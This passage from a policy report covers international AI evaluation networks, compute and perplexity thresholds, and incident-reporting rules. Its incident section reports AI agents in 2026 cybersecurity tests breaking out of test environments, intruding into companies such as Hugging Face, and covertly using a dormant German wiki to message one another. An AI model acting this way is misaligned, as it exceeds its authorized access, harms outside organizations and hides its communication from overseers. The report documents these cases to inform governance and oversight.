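| Member | Among the eleven states with a model? | Exercises it led or co-led | Exercises in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | No | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | No | 3 | 3 |
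| United States | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | No | 0 | 2 |
| France | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| European Union | Through France and Germany | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | No | 0 | 0 |

Building models and testing them seem to be different skills. The two institutes that led every exercise are from states outside the eleven, while Canada, where Cohere is based, has no recorded model runs. Canadian staff translated prompts, judged responses and analyzed results. Kenya's institute did similar work in the second exercise and wrote ten new tasks on fraud and phishing for the third, but Singapore's institute ran those tasks and designed the scoring. The published reports may understate what the smaller participants did, and Canada may have chosen its role.

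Adan and colleagues argue that joint testing can widen participation without giving new participants the ability to test on their own. They recommend that each participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. Their concern is mainly fairness to poorer countries, but the point also matters for safety, because an institute that has only annotated other institutes' results is poorly prepared to test a powerful model from its own country.

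Five of the eleven states with a model are not members of the Network: China, India, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. Germany takes part only through the EU. China's absence is the most serious because it is one of the two or three states within a year of the frontier. India's absence has already affected the work. The institutes tested models in Telugu and Hindi without an Indian member, and in the second exercise Canada's institute relied on a single native speaker to judge the Telugu responses. In the third exercise, the automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

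### What the 2026 guidance asks of an evaluator

The members completed their first guidance document in July 2026, when they met in Seoul. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* is for third-party evaluators, and it covers automated tests of what a model can do. It expects an evaluator to:

- decide why the test is necessary, and define the ability in question precisely;
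- choose a benchmark that measures this ability, is neither too easy nor too hard, and is unlikely to have been in the model's training data;
- adjust prompts and settings until the model performs at the level relevant to the test's purpose;
- validate any automated judge against human verdicts on a representative sample;
- keep full logs, report uncertainty, and read transcripts for signs that the model cheated or recognized the test.

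In the third step, an evaluator who tries many prompts on the same questions may find one that happens to suit those questions, and so overestimate the model's ability. The guidance therefore recommends splitting the questions. With a benchmark of 200, an evaluator might use five to explore, 150 to tune the prompts and the remaining 45 only for the final result.

Much of this guidance comes from an American draft, NIST's document on automated evaluations. NIST had already noted in February that the Network's consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts. Starting from an American draft may have helped the ten members agree faster, but it could make the standard less attractive to China.

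The guidance doesn't cover tests of agents, safeguards or how a model tends to behave, or studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. Yet the Network's joint exercises had concentrated on safeguards and agents. For agents, the guidance refers evaluators to other publications. Guidance on testing agents is urgently needed because, according to Schwab and colleagues, UK AISI recorded nineteen cases, in ten test runs, of agents taking unauthorized action against real systems and people. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the Network's members will turn to agents next.

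Interpreting the results is also out of scope. Two institutes could follow every step, get the same score for the same model and still disagree about whether it was too dangerous to release. No member has to test any particular model, publish the result or act on it.

Three institutes have since offered answers to some of the questions left open in February. Canada's institute argues for publishing as much as possible about an evaluation while withholding sensitive details, such as test questions on biological weapons. France's recommends that evaluators with few resources first ask what decision a test could change, and begin with quick tests. Singapore's discusses how to test a complete AI system, since the model is only one part of it.

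### When a government funds both the developer and the tester

A new domestic developer can make a country's institute better at its job. A government that pays for a model can require the developer to hand it over for testing before release. Many outside evaluators lack such access. For example, none of the five African benchmarking projects that Adan and colleagues studied had documented pre-release access to a model. The institute can also hire people who have trained large models, and it may get computing power that no foreign company can withdraw.

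A government that funds a national model has a reason to want a good result from the institute that evaluates it. A minister who has spent billions on the model will not welcome a report that it helps people build weapons, particularly if the ministry also sets the institute's budget. So a national program can make an institute more independent of foreign companies but less independent of a domestic developer.

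A biased institute could make a model look safer without falsifying anything. It could use a lenient automated judge, which in the Japanese example would have cut the reported failure rate by half or more. It could also spend little effort looking for prompts that bring out a dangerous ability, then truthfully report that it had not found the ability. Shared methods make both tricks easier to notice if the institute publishes enough detail for others to check.

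The second exercise involved a mild version of this conflict. The institutes tested a model from Mistral AI, in which the French state investment bank holds shares, and France's institute was one of the annotators. Japan's institute noted that annotators could see which model they were judging, and suggested hiding this in future. Nothing indicates that French staff favored Mistral, and they had little reason to, since the published report doesn't show which model got which score. The arrangement would be inadequate if a bad score could delay a release.

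South Korea's competition to choose a national model shows what one government measured when it was also the sponsor. The science ministry awarded points under three headings, none of which was safety, though safety may have counted within the benchmarks or the expert assessments. Lee reports that the ministry raised the weight of usability in the expert assessment from 10 to 15 points and put more emphasis on the models' independence. In Lee's account of the dispute over Motif's elimination, neither the company nor the ministry mentions safety.

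The ministry also published only the highest and average scores in each category. It said it wanted to avoid harming the companies and had considered whether they were willing to disclose their scores. A ministry that withholds a company's usability score for these reasons would probably be even more reluctant to publish evidence that the company's model was dangerous.

Institutes could reduce the conflict by checking each other's work. In the third exercise, the Australian, Japanese and Korean institutes reviewed Singapore's annotations of the English results. For national models, a foreign institute could similarly rerun a random sample of the tests and judge the responses without knowing which developer's model produced them. This would be fairly cheap, and it would not require the developer's permission for open-weight models.

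### Where the law requires evaluation

Evaluation norms matter more when developers must submit to testing. Schwab and colleagues looked for such duties in nineteen middle powers and the European Union. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched each jurisdiction's laws, regulations, official guidance and strategies for provisions on assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded where they had searched and found nothing, and outside experts checked the findings for every jurisdiction.

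A study of twenty jurisdictions found 101 relevant laws and policy documents. Sixteen of the jurisdictions address at least three of the study's four subjects, but only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the study legally requires model developers to have their models evaluated. Almost all the public bodies that evaluate models lack the power to act on what they find. Cohere in Canada, Noetra in Japan and Sarvam in India therefore face no such requirement at home, although the EU's rules could still reach them.

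The study leaves out the United States and China, military and national security rules, and companies' voluntary commitments. Schwab and colleagues chose the jurisdictions deliberately, so the percentages do not describe middle powers in general. They also based their categories partly on EU law, which makes the EU look more complete. The 22 percent is a share of provisions, so it measures how much of the text is binding, not how demanding the duties are.

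The results offer little support for the idea that states with developers are less willing to regulate them. Only the EU and South Korea legally require AI providers across the whole economy to assess their models' risks, and both have well-known developers. Australia, Kenya, Singapore and the UK have no such law in force. This is the opposite of the pattern that idea implies, but two cases can't settle the matter, and a government with no developers may see little point in regulating them.

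### Easy agreement and costly agreement

A hopeful reading of the Network's record is that technical agreement is easy to extend to more states because no state loses by it. A good test is useful to every government, and more members bring more languages and more people to find mistakes. The Network has been durable. South Korea and Japan started or greatly enlarged their national programs after it was founded, and both still take part. The United States missed the third exercise, but the other institutes used CAISI's version of one of the hacking benchmarks, and CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting a few months later.

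Skeptics can argue, with some justification, that the Network held together because it stopped making difficult demands of its members. The members took "safety" out of the name, published no further joint exercises and wrote guidance that leaves out safeguards, agents and the meaning of the results. But the Network had never demanded much. In both the second and third exercises, the institutes said that improving their methods mattered more than the results, and they did not reveal which model had done badly. No government had to delay a model in 2025 either. In 2026, the shared work covered a narrower range of dangers than before.

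The Network had ten members in 2024 and has the same ten now, so its record can't show whether agreement would survive a growing membership. The record does show that governments can keep cooperating on methods after they start funding developers, as long as the results have no consequences. Governments can keep to a common test more easily than to a promise of restraint, but so far the members have agreed only on parts of such a test.

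More demanding norms would give governments with national developers something to lose. Members might have to let another country's institute test a model before release, publish the results under the developer's name, or delay a model that fails. The number of members with a national model at stake would then matter more than the total number of members. It may be best to agree on such rules soon, since neither Noetra nor South Korea's frontier project has produced a model yet, and their governments don't know whether their models would pass.

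## Do compute thresholds still work when more states train large models?

Governments mostly use compute thresholds to decide which models an institute should test for dangers. A developer can estimate training compute by multiplying the model's parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, then by six, because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), a figure Meta could have calculated before training began.

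Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, describe a compute threshold as a first filter that picks out possibly dangerous models for regulators to examine more closely. A filter that takes little effort to apply can still be useful if it catches some harmless models, but it fails if it misses the dangerous ones or catches more models than regulators have time to examine. An increase in the number of developers could cause either problem.

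### The thresholds in force

| Law | Starts | Training compute above | Other conditions | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025 | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | Notify the Commission; evaluate and secure the model; reduce serious risks; report incidents |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 10²⁶ | Most duties need revenue above $500 million | Publish a report with each new model; large developers also publish a safety framework |
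| South Korea's AI Basic Act | January 2026 | 10²⁶ | Further criteria set by the science ministry | Assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life; monitor incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework; report incidents |

Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect in January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the law will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, the first such requirement in an American state.

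In the EU, a model above the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk. The developer can contest this, and the Commission can impose the same duties on a model below the threshold if it finds the model similarly capable. The other laws rely more on the threshold itself.

A model can exceed the EU's compute threshold but not California's. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral AI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Mistral Large 2, twice the EU's threshold and about a fifth of the one in California's SB 53. If Mistral released a new model trained with the same compute, it would have to evaluate the model for the European market but would have no duties under SB 53. A developer above both thresholds can't simply reuse its paperwork. According to a comparison that Schwab and colleagues cite, California's law is built around "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", neither of which has a direct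 counterpart in EU law.

The revenue tests create a larger gap for national programs. California and New York added them to spare small companies, but a state-funded developer can train a very large model with almost no revenue. Noetra could offer a model well above 10²⁶ FLOP to New Yorkers without being subject to any of the duties in the table, unless New York counted a shareholder such as SoftBank as Noetra's affiliate.

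### How quickly national programs would cross them

The time a developer needs to reach a threshold depends on how many chips it has, how fast they are, and their utilization, which is the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice. NVIDIA rates its Rubin GPU at 17.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for training with 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumes utilization between 20 and 60 percent, and gives 25 percent as a plausible figure for 8-bit training. At 25 percent, each Rubin GPU would perform about 4.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and South Korea's planned 10,000 GPUs would perform 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP per day.

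The table applies the same method to other programs. The figures assume that one model uses the whole cluster and that the two finalists in South Korea's existing competition receive B200s. Each finalist is due to get 1,000 GPUs (Nam).

| Developer | Chips | Days to 10²⁵ FLOP | Days to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finalist in South Korea's competition | 1,000 B200s | 103 | 1,029 |
| Mistral AI | 3,000 H200s | 78 | 780 |
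| Sarvam AI | 4,096 H100s | 57 | 571 |
| South Korea's frontier project | 10,000 Rubins | 2.6 | 26 |
| Noetra | 27,500 Rubins | 1.0 | 10 |

These figures are rough. With 16-bit numbers and 50 percent utilization, the Korean project would need 58 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP and Noetra would need 21. At 20 percent utilization, those times would rise to 145 and 53 days. The laws count every operation equally, whatever its precision, so chips that are faster at low precision put a fixed threshold within reach of more developers.

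The 10²⁵ threshold now covers nearly any serious program. A developer could reach it in 100 days with about 265 Rubin GPUs, costing around $15 million at Morgan Stanley's estimated price. Reaching 10²⁶ in the same time would take about 2,650 GPUs and $146 million, excluding servers and buildings. A 10²⁶ threshold would still leave out the existing Korean teams, Mistral and Sarvam if they use only the chips in the table, but not the new Korean project or Noetra.

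South Korea's frontier project could therefore become one of the first domestic developers covered by the country's threshold. The science ministry, which enforces the act, also sponsors the project and would hold shares in it. The largest fine under the act is 30 million won, about $22,000, so the threshold matters less here than whether the ministry is willing to enforce it.

### Forecasts and what has happened since

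Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would exceed each threshold. They projected the world's total AI compute, assumed that 30 to 40 percent of it would go to training models for release, and divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The ranges in the table are their 90 percent intervals.

| Models released by the end of the year | 2025 | 2026 | 2028 |
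|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |

Epoch AI similarly expected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. For 2027, its conservative scenario gave about 10 and its aggressive scenario about 80. Epoch AI's forecast and Kumar and Manning's extrapolate from the same database, so their agreement is weak evidence. When Kumar and Manning tested their method against 2020 to 2023, every observed count fell within their intervals, but they had used data from those years to build the model.

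Later data offer a better but still limited test. At the end of 2024, there were 24 known models above 10²⁵ FLOP. By mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33, two of them above 10²⁶. That was roughly on pace for the lower threshold and perhaps slightly behind for the higher one. Models released since then are harder to count because companies disclose less. Where they publish no training details, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores, and in tests these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Another 22 models could have been above or below 10²⁵.

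So far, the leading companies' frequent releases have contributed much more to the rising number of large models than national programs have. Twelve developers trained the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic trained 19 of them. Only three models came from outside the United States and China, two from Mistral and one from the Saudi oil company Aramco.

This could change once the new clusters open. If South Korea's project and Noetra each devoted 30 percent of their capacity to models for release, as Kumar and Manning assume for 2027 and 2028, South Korea's project could train about four models a year at 10²⁶ FLOP and Noetra about eleven. Both would more likely train a few larger models. Either way, a regulator that supervised developers instead of individual models would have only two more developers to supervise.

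### Getting more from less compute

Better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Epoch AI reports estimates of this reduction ranging from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. At these rates, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take only 10²⁵ between 17 months and four years from now. Late entrants benefit most, because they can adopt methods that others have already published.

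The threshold therefore has to move in different directions for different risks. It must rise to follow the frontier as the leading developers use more compute, but fall to keep covering models that can help with a particular kind of cyberattack as those models need less compute to train. A low threshold was manageable when a dozen developers could exceed it, but becomes much harder to administer when any state with a few hundred new GPUs can.

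Distillation lets a developer gain capabilities without doing all the training that produced them. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters writes a trillion tokens of training data for a smaller model. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so producing the data would take 2 × 10²³ FLOP, only 2 percent of the EU threshold. The EU's law counts compute that a developer uses to generate synthetic data, but this adds little to the total. Training the stronger model took far more compute, perhaps 10²⁶ FLOP or more, but another company did that training.

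The dispute over distillation is mainly between the United States and China. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). A US official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

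Both governments could be right, since a standard technique can also help a competitor catch up. The problem for thresholds is that an outsider can't tell from a model's training compute how much of its ability came from elsewhere. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in June 2025, tried to address this by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. But a regulator can apply such a rule only if it can prove where the training data came from, and the best evidence may be in the foreign company's usage logs.

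A developer can also start from an open-weight model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that means more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Most national adaptations use far less. The rule spares small developers these duties, but a modification can remove a model's safeguards with very little compute.

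Finally, users can spend more compute when they run the model. Letting it make a hundred attempts at each problem can improve the results considerably without changing its training compute. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets feedback on its results, is part of training, so it counts toward the threshold in both the EU and California. It can still make a threshold less informative if a given amount of compute adds more capability during reinforcement learning than in the earlier stage of training.

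### Watching more sites

A regulator that doesn't trust developers' own figures has to monitor data centers, and the amount of work depends on the size of the smallest site a developer could use to break the rule. NVIDIA's design for a 100-megawatt data center holds 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or 2.5 kilowatts each. A site that can reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days therefore needs about 6.6 megawatts, while one that can reach 10²⁵ needs only 0.7. Large sites are few and hard to hide, but a 0.7-megawatt site could occupy part of an ordinary commercial data center.

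Inspection costs rise at least in proportion to the number of sites. Each new country adds fixed costs, because inspectors need legal permission, secure ways to handle secrets and an agreement on what they may see. Developers could also split a training run among several sites, each too small to attract attention. Long-distance connections slow such runs, but if distributed training improves, inspectors would have to watch much smaller sites.

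The concentrated chip supply offsets some of this. Five more national programs would probably mean five more large customers for Nvidia, and inspectors could use its sales records to decide where to start. The number of chips also limits how much computation even a secretive program can do. At 25 percent utilization, 10,000 Rubin GPUs can perform at most about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year.

Sales records are less useful for chips that a customer resells or rents out, since the buyer may not be the developer. They also don't cover chips from other suppliers. Epoch AI's list includes Pangu Ultra, which Huawei trained on its own processors with an estimated 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If Huawei exported enough of these processors, monitoring would need China's cooperation even in countries with no Chinese developer. For now, national programs complicate monitoring less than they would if each had its own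 chip factories.

### A threshold as an international limit

The thresholds in force impose obligations on developers but do not forbid training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, proposed a ban in its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Clusters more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to be in monitored facilities.

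At 25 percent utilization, 16 H100s would take about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and four years to reach 10²⁴, so the owner of a slightly smaller, unmonitored cluster could do some research but could hardly exceed the main limit.

The limit is so low because training methods keep improving. Starting from a frontier of 10²⁶ FLOP, a limit of 10²⁴ would leave a hundredfold margin. At the rates Epoch AI reports, developers would use up this margin in three to eight years and could then match the older frontier models without breaking the limit. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make training more efficient. This research is much harder to monitor than large data centers.

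A treaty with MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would need many more parties than a pause on only the most advanced models, which would at first require the consent of two or three states. South Korea's planned cluster could exceed the limit in about six hours, and Noetra's in about two. Even Switzerland's Apertus, with 70 billion parameters and about 15 trillion tokens of training data, took roughly six times the permitted compute. The limit would therefore apply to nearly every state with a serious program of its own, including some that pose no risk of overtaking the leaders soon.

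The choice of compute limit depends on how long a halt has to last. States can agree more easily on a high limit because most national programs are below it, but those behind the frontier will approach it within a few years. A low limit lasts longer but requires states to give up programs they have already paid for.

### Limiting perplexity instead

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits based on a model's performance instead of its compute. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested using a model's perplexity after pretraining, the long first stage of training on a very large body of text. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and better models have lower perplexity. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

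*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Pachocki wanted companies to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay within them until they understood their models' behavior and could monitor it better. It also reports that OpenAI's published scores fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for its newest models. These are presumably losses, since perplexity can't be lower than 1.

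OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea on 30 November. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which could loosen as safety methods improved. They argued that cautious companies need shared rules to avoid falling behind. OpenAI said its pause in training and testing its most capable models that September had come "at a real competitive cost". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

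One of the main problems with compute thresholds is that more efficient training lets developers build more capable models without crossing them. A limit based on perplexity, which is calculated from a model's loss, would solve this. If a developer found a way to reach the same loss with a tenth of the compute, it would still reach the limit at the same capability. Lorica (2026) writes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has also remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete.

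Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but listed three drawbacks. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarizes them:

- Loss misses what a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.
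- A developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse without making the finished model weaker.
- Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behavior. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

The first objection is strong. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its capability index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone would have missed much of that progress. Pachocki had already said that the limits should use other measurements too, so the two scientists disagree mainly about how much to rely on loss.

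More developers would make models harder to compare. Companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so readers can compare the shapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves but not their heights, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. A common limit would require a shared set of test texts. Those texts would have to cover more languages if Korean and Japanese developers were involved, because a model trained mainly on Japanese could look weak on an English test. An evaluation institute could solve this fairly cheaply if it had access to the models before reinforcement learning.

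Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures could be combined with a waiting period after a new model finishes training, as Amodei had proposed. They are more closely tied to the dangers people worry about than compute is, but they require difficult tests of a finished model, so a government can't use them to identify which of its developers will need attention next year.

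### Designs for many developers

A threshold that moves with the frontier would keep the number of covered models fairly constant. Kumar and Manning forecast, with wide uncertainty, that 14 to 16 new models a year would fall within a factor of ten of the largest training run, even as the number above any fixed threshold grew. If the largest run had used 10²⁸ FLOP, the threshold would be a tenth of that, or 10²⁷. South Korea's project would be exempt because it would reach only 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, while Noetra would be just above the threshold.

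A threshold that rises with the largest training run suits duties meant for leading developers, but more states training large models would make its weaknesses worse. The largest companies often keep their training compute secret, so regulators in many countries would need a confidential way to learn the current maximum. A model could become exempt because someone else trained a larger one, even if it could still help with a cyberattack. The threshold also could not limit the frontier, because it would rise with every larger training run.

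A fixed, fairly low threshold followed by capability tests seems likely to last longest for most evaluation and security duties. A developer whose model crossed the threshold would have to register it and submit to a short screening, and only the results would trigger more demanding duties. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply about 32 new models above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. If a screening took two evaluator-weeks and a full evaluation took 40, screening all 32 models and fully evaluating ten would take 464 evaluator-weeks, compared with 1,280 to fully evaluate every model. Countries could divide the screenings if they accepted each other's results.

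Governments would have to change current laws in three ways for this to work with national programs. They would need to drop the revenue test for state-funded developers, so that a developer isn't exempt just because its money comes from a ministry instead of sales. They would also need the power, which the Commission already has, to cover a capable model below the threshold, because distilled and adapted models will often fall below it. And they would need to have a body other than the sponsoring ministry decide whether a national model has passed.

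## Will states share incidents that involve their own developers?

When evaluations and compute thresholds miss a danger, other developers need to hear about it quickly. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and the testing institute UK AISI each disclosed that models had acted against real outside systems during tests. Almost none of these disclosures was clearly required by law.

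### The incidents of 2026

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models and datasets, announced that an automated agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said its own models had done it during an internal test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion before the two companies' security teams made contact. OpenAI had missed several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

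OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company started reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. On 27 July it told the three affected organizations and Irregular, the outside testing firm whose environments had mistakenly been connected to the internet. It published its findings on 30 July. Neither of the two organizations it had reached had noticed anything. Infosecurity Magazine reported that in September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, which its first automated search had missed.

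Irregular also ran tests for Anthropic's competitors. In late July it told Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had breached outside systems in its tests, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026). These breaches were separate from the Hugging Face breach, which happened in OpenAI's own test. Meta disclosed its case on 5 August. Google confirmed in September that its models had entered three companies' servers in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it, according to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026). If Irregular's account is right, Google had by then known for about seven weeks.

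UK AISI found its incident on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, in 10 of 122 test runs. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access, so no model escaped. It stopped the tests within about an hour and told GitHub, the software platform the agents had used, before publishing its account on 4 August. A reader's comment under Schneier (2026), *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, lists the American testing body CAISI among those the institute brought in. A blog comment is weak evidence, but if it is right, Britain promptly told the US government about an incident involving American models. Britain could do this fairly easily because it has no national model to protect.

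The dates suggest that each warning led to the next. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look, Anthropic told Irregular, and Irregular told its other customers. Without OpenAI's disclosure, the break-ins in Irregular's tests might have stayed unknown for much longer.

Governments learned of the incidents largely from the companies. A European Commission official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission before going public, according to the unsigned article *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

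### What the rules require

| Arrangement | What it covers | Deadline | Who gets the report | Would a foreign government be told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious incidents with the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; 5 or 15 days in most cases under the code | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | EU members might be; no duty to tell others |
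| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days | The state's emergency services office | No duty |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | The state government | No duty |
| OECD reporting framework | A common format for reports | None | Whoever adopts the format | Only if someone sends or publishes the report |
| Paris Call | Serious incidents | None | Other signatories | Yes, in principle, if it signed |
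| US–China channel | AI incidents | None announced | The other government | Yes, but only the US and China |

California's law was in force in July but did not apply to the OpenAI hack. KQED reports that the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill. At a hearing in August, a state official said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, Mission Local reported. OpenAI once opposed the law but has since asked California to toughen it, according to The Next Web.

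New York's deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). But New York uses the same term as California, "critical safety incident", so a similar break-in could fall outside both laws, and the deadline would then not apply.

The EU's definition also depends on serious harm, but it includes harm to property and fundamental rights as well as to people. Under the code of practice, a developer has five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 to report other serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes a case that tested these rules, in which OpenAI's agents occupied a dormant German website for two months and used it to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this. OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September and later filed a report, but the Commission would not say when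 it was filed.

The article points out two gaps. No reporting deadline clearly applies when an AI behaves in ways nobody intended but does no measurable harm. The EU's reporting requirements also start only when a developer puts a model on the market, and OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was never released. A national program could therefore have a serious accident during development without having to report it to the EU.

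Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the Californian and EU rules, which found that neither requires developers to report near misses or combines related incidents that are individually too small to count. The break-ins in Irregular's tests were related incidents of this kind. The law covers less elsewhere, and only eleven of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped have any provisions in all four areas they studied, including incident reporting.

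California's emergency office may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a legal website. The statute does not list foreign governments among the recipients. The EU's rules are more useful to outsiders in one respect, because they require American companies to report directly to a foreign authority whether or not the US government agrees. Smaller markets lack the leverage to demand this, and a developer that serves only its own country can avoid the duty.

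The OECD's framework has 29 reporting criteria, according to AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents*. The framework would help governments compare reports. The European Commission (2025) says in draft guidance that it wants to align its own incident monitoring with the framework where possible. But the OECD can't require anyone to report. Its public incident monitor listed the Meta case on 6 August, a day after Meta announced it.

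Two newer arrangements are meant to help countries share warnings. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the agreement sets no deadlines, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. In September, the American government announced a channel with China for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel includes the two most important states but no middle powers.

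### Who pays for a report

Disclosure hurt the companies. A day after launching its first coding agent, Meta had to announce that its agents had gone rogue (Osmonbekov, 2026). Two days later, US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive questioning the company's safeguards and governance. In December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. The investigations may be justified, but other developers will notice that they target the first two companies to disclose.

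A government that owns or funds a developer bears some of these losses too. Its stake may lose value, and the minister who championed the program has to explain what went wrong. Other countries benefit from the warning without bearing these losses.

A promise made in advance can help, because no state yet knows which of them will have the next incident. Suppose each report is worth 2 to every other state and costs the reporting state 5. After an incident, a selfish state keeps quiet. But if all the states promise beforehand to report, a state that expects to be the source of a share s of the incidents gains on average

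2(1 − s) − 5s

per incident. This is positive if s is below about 29 percent. Two states with equal shares would each lose 1.5 per incident and would not make the promise, while five equal states would each gain 0.6. More developers can thus make a reporting agreement more attractive, provided they are spread across countries. At present, nearly all the known incidents involve American models, so the United States would give many more warnings than it received.

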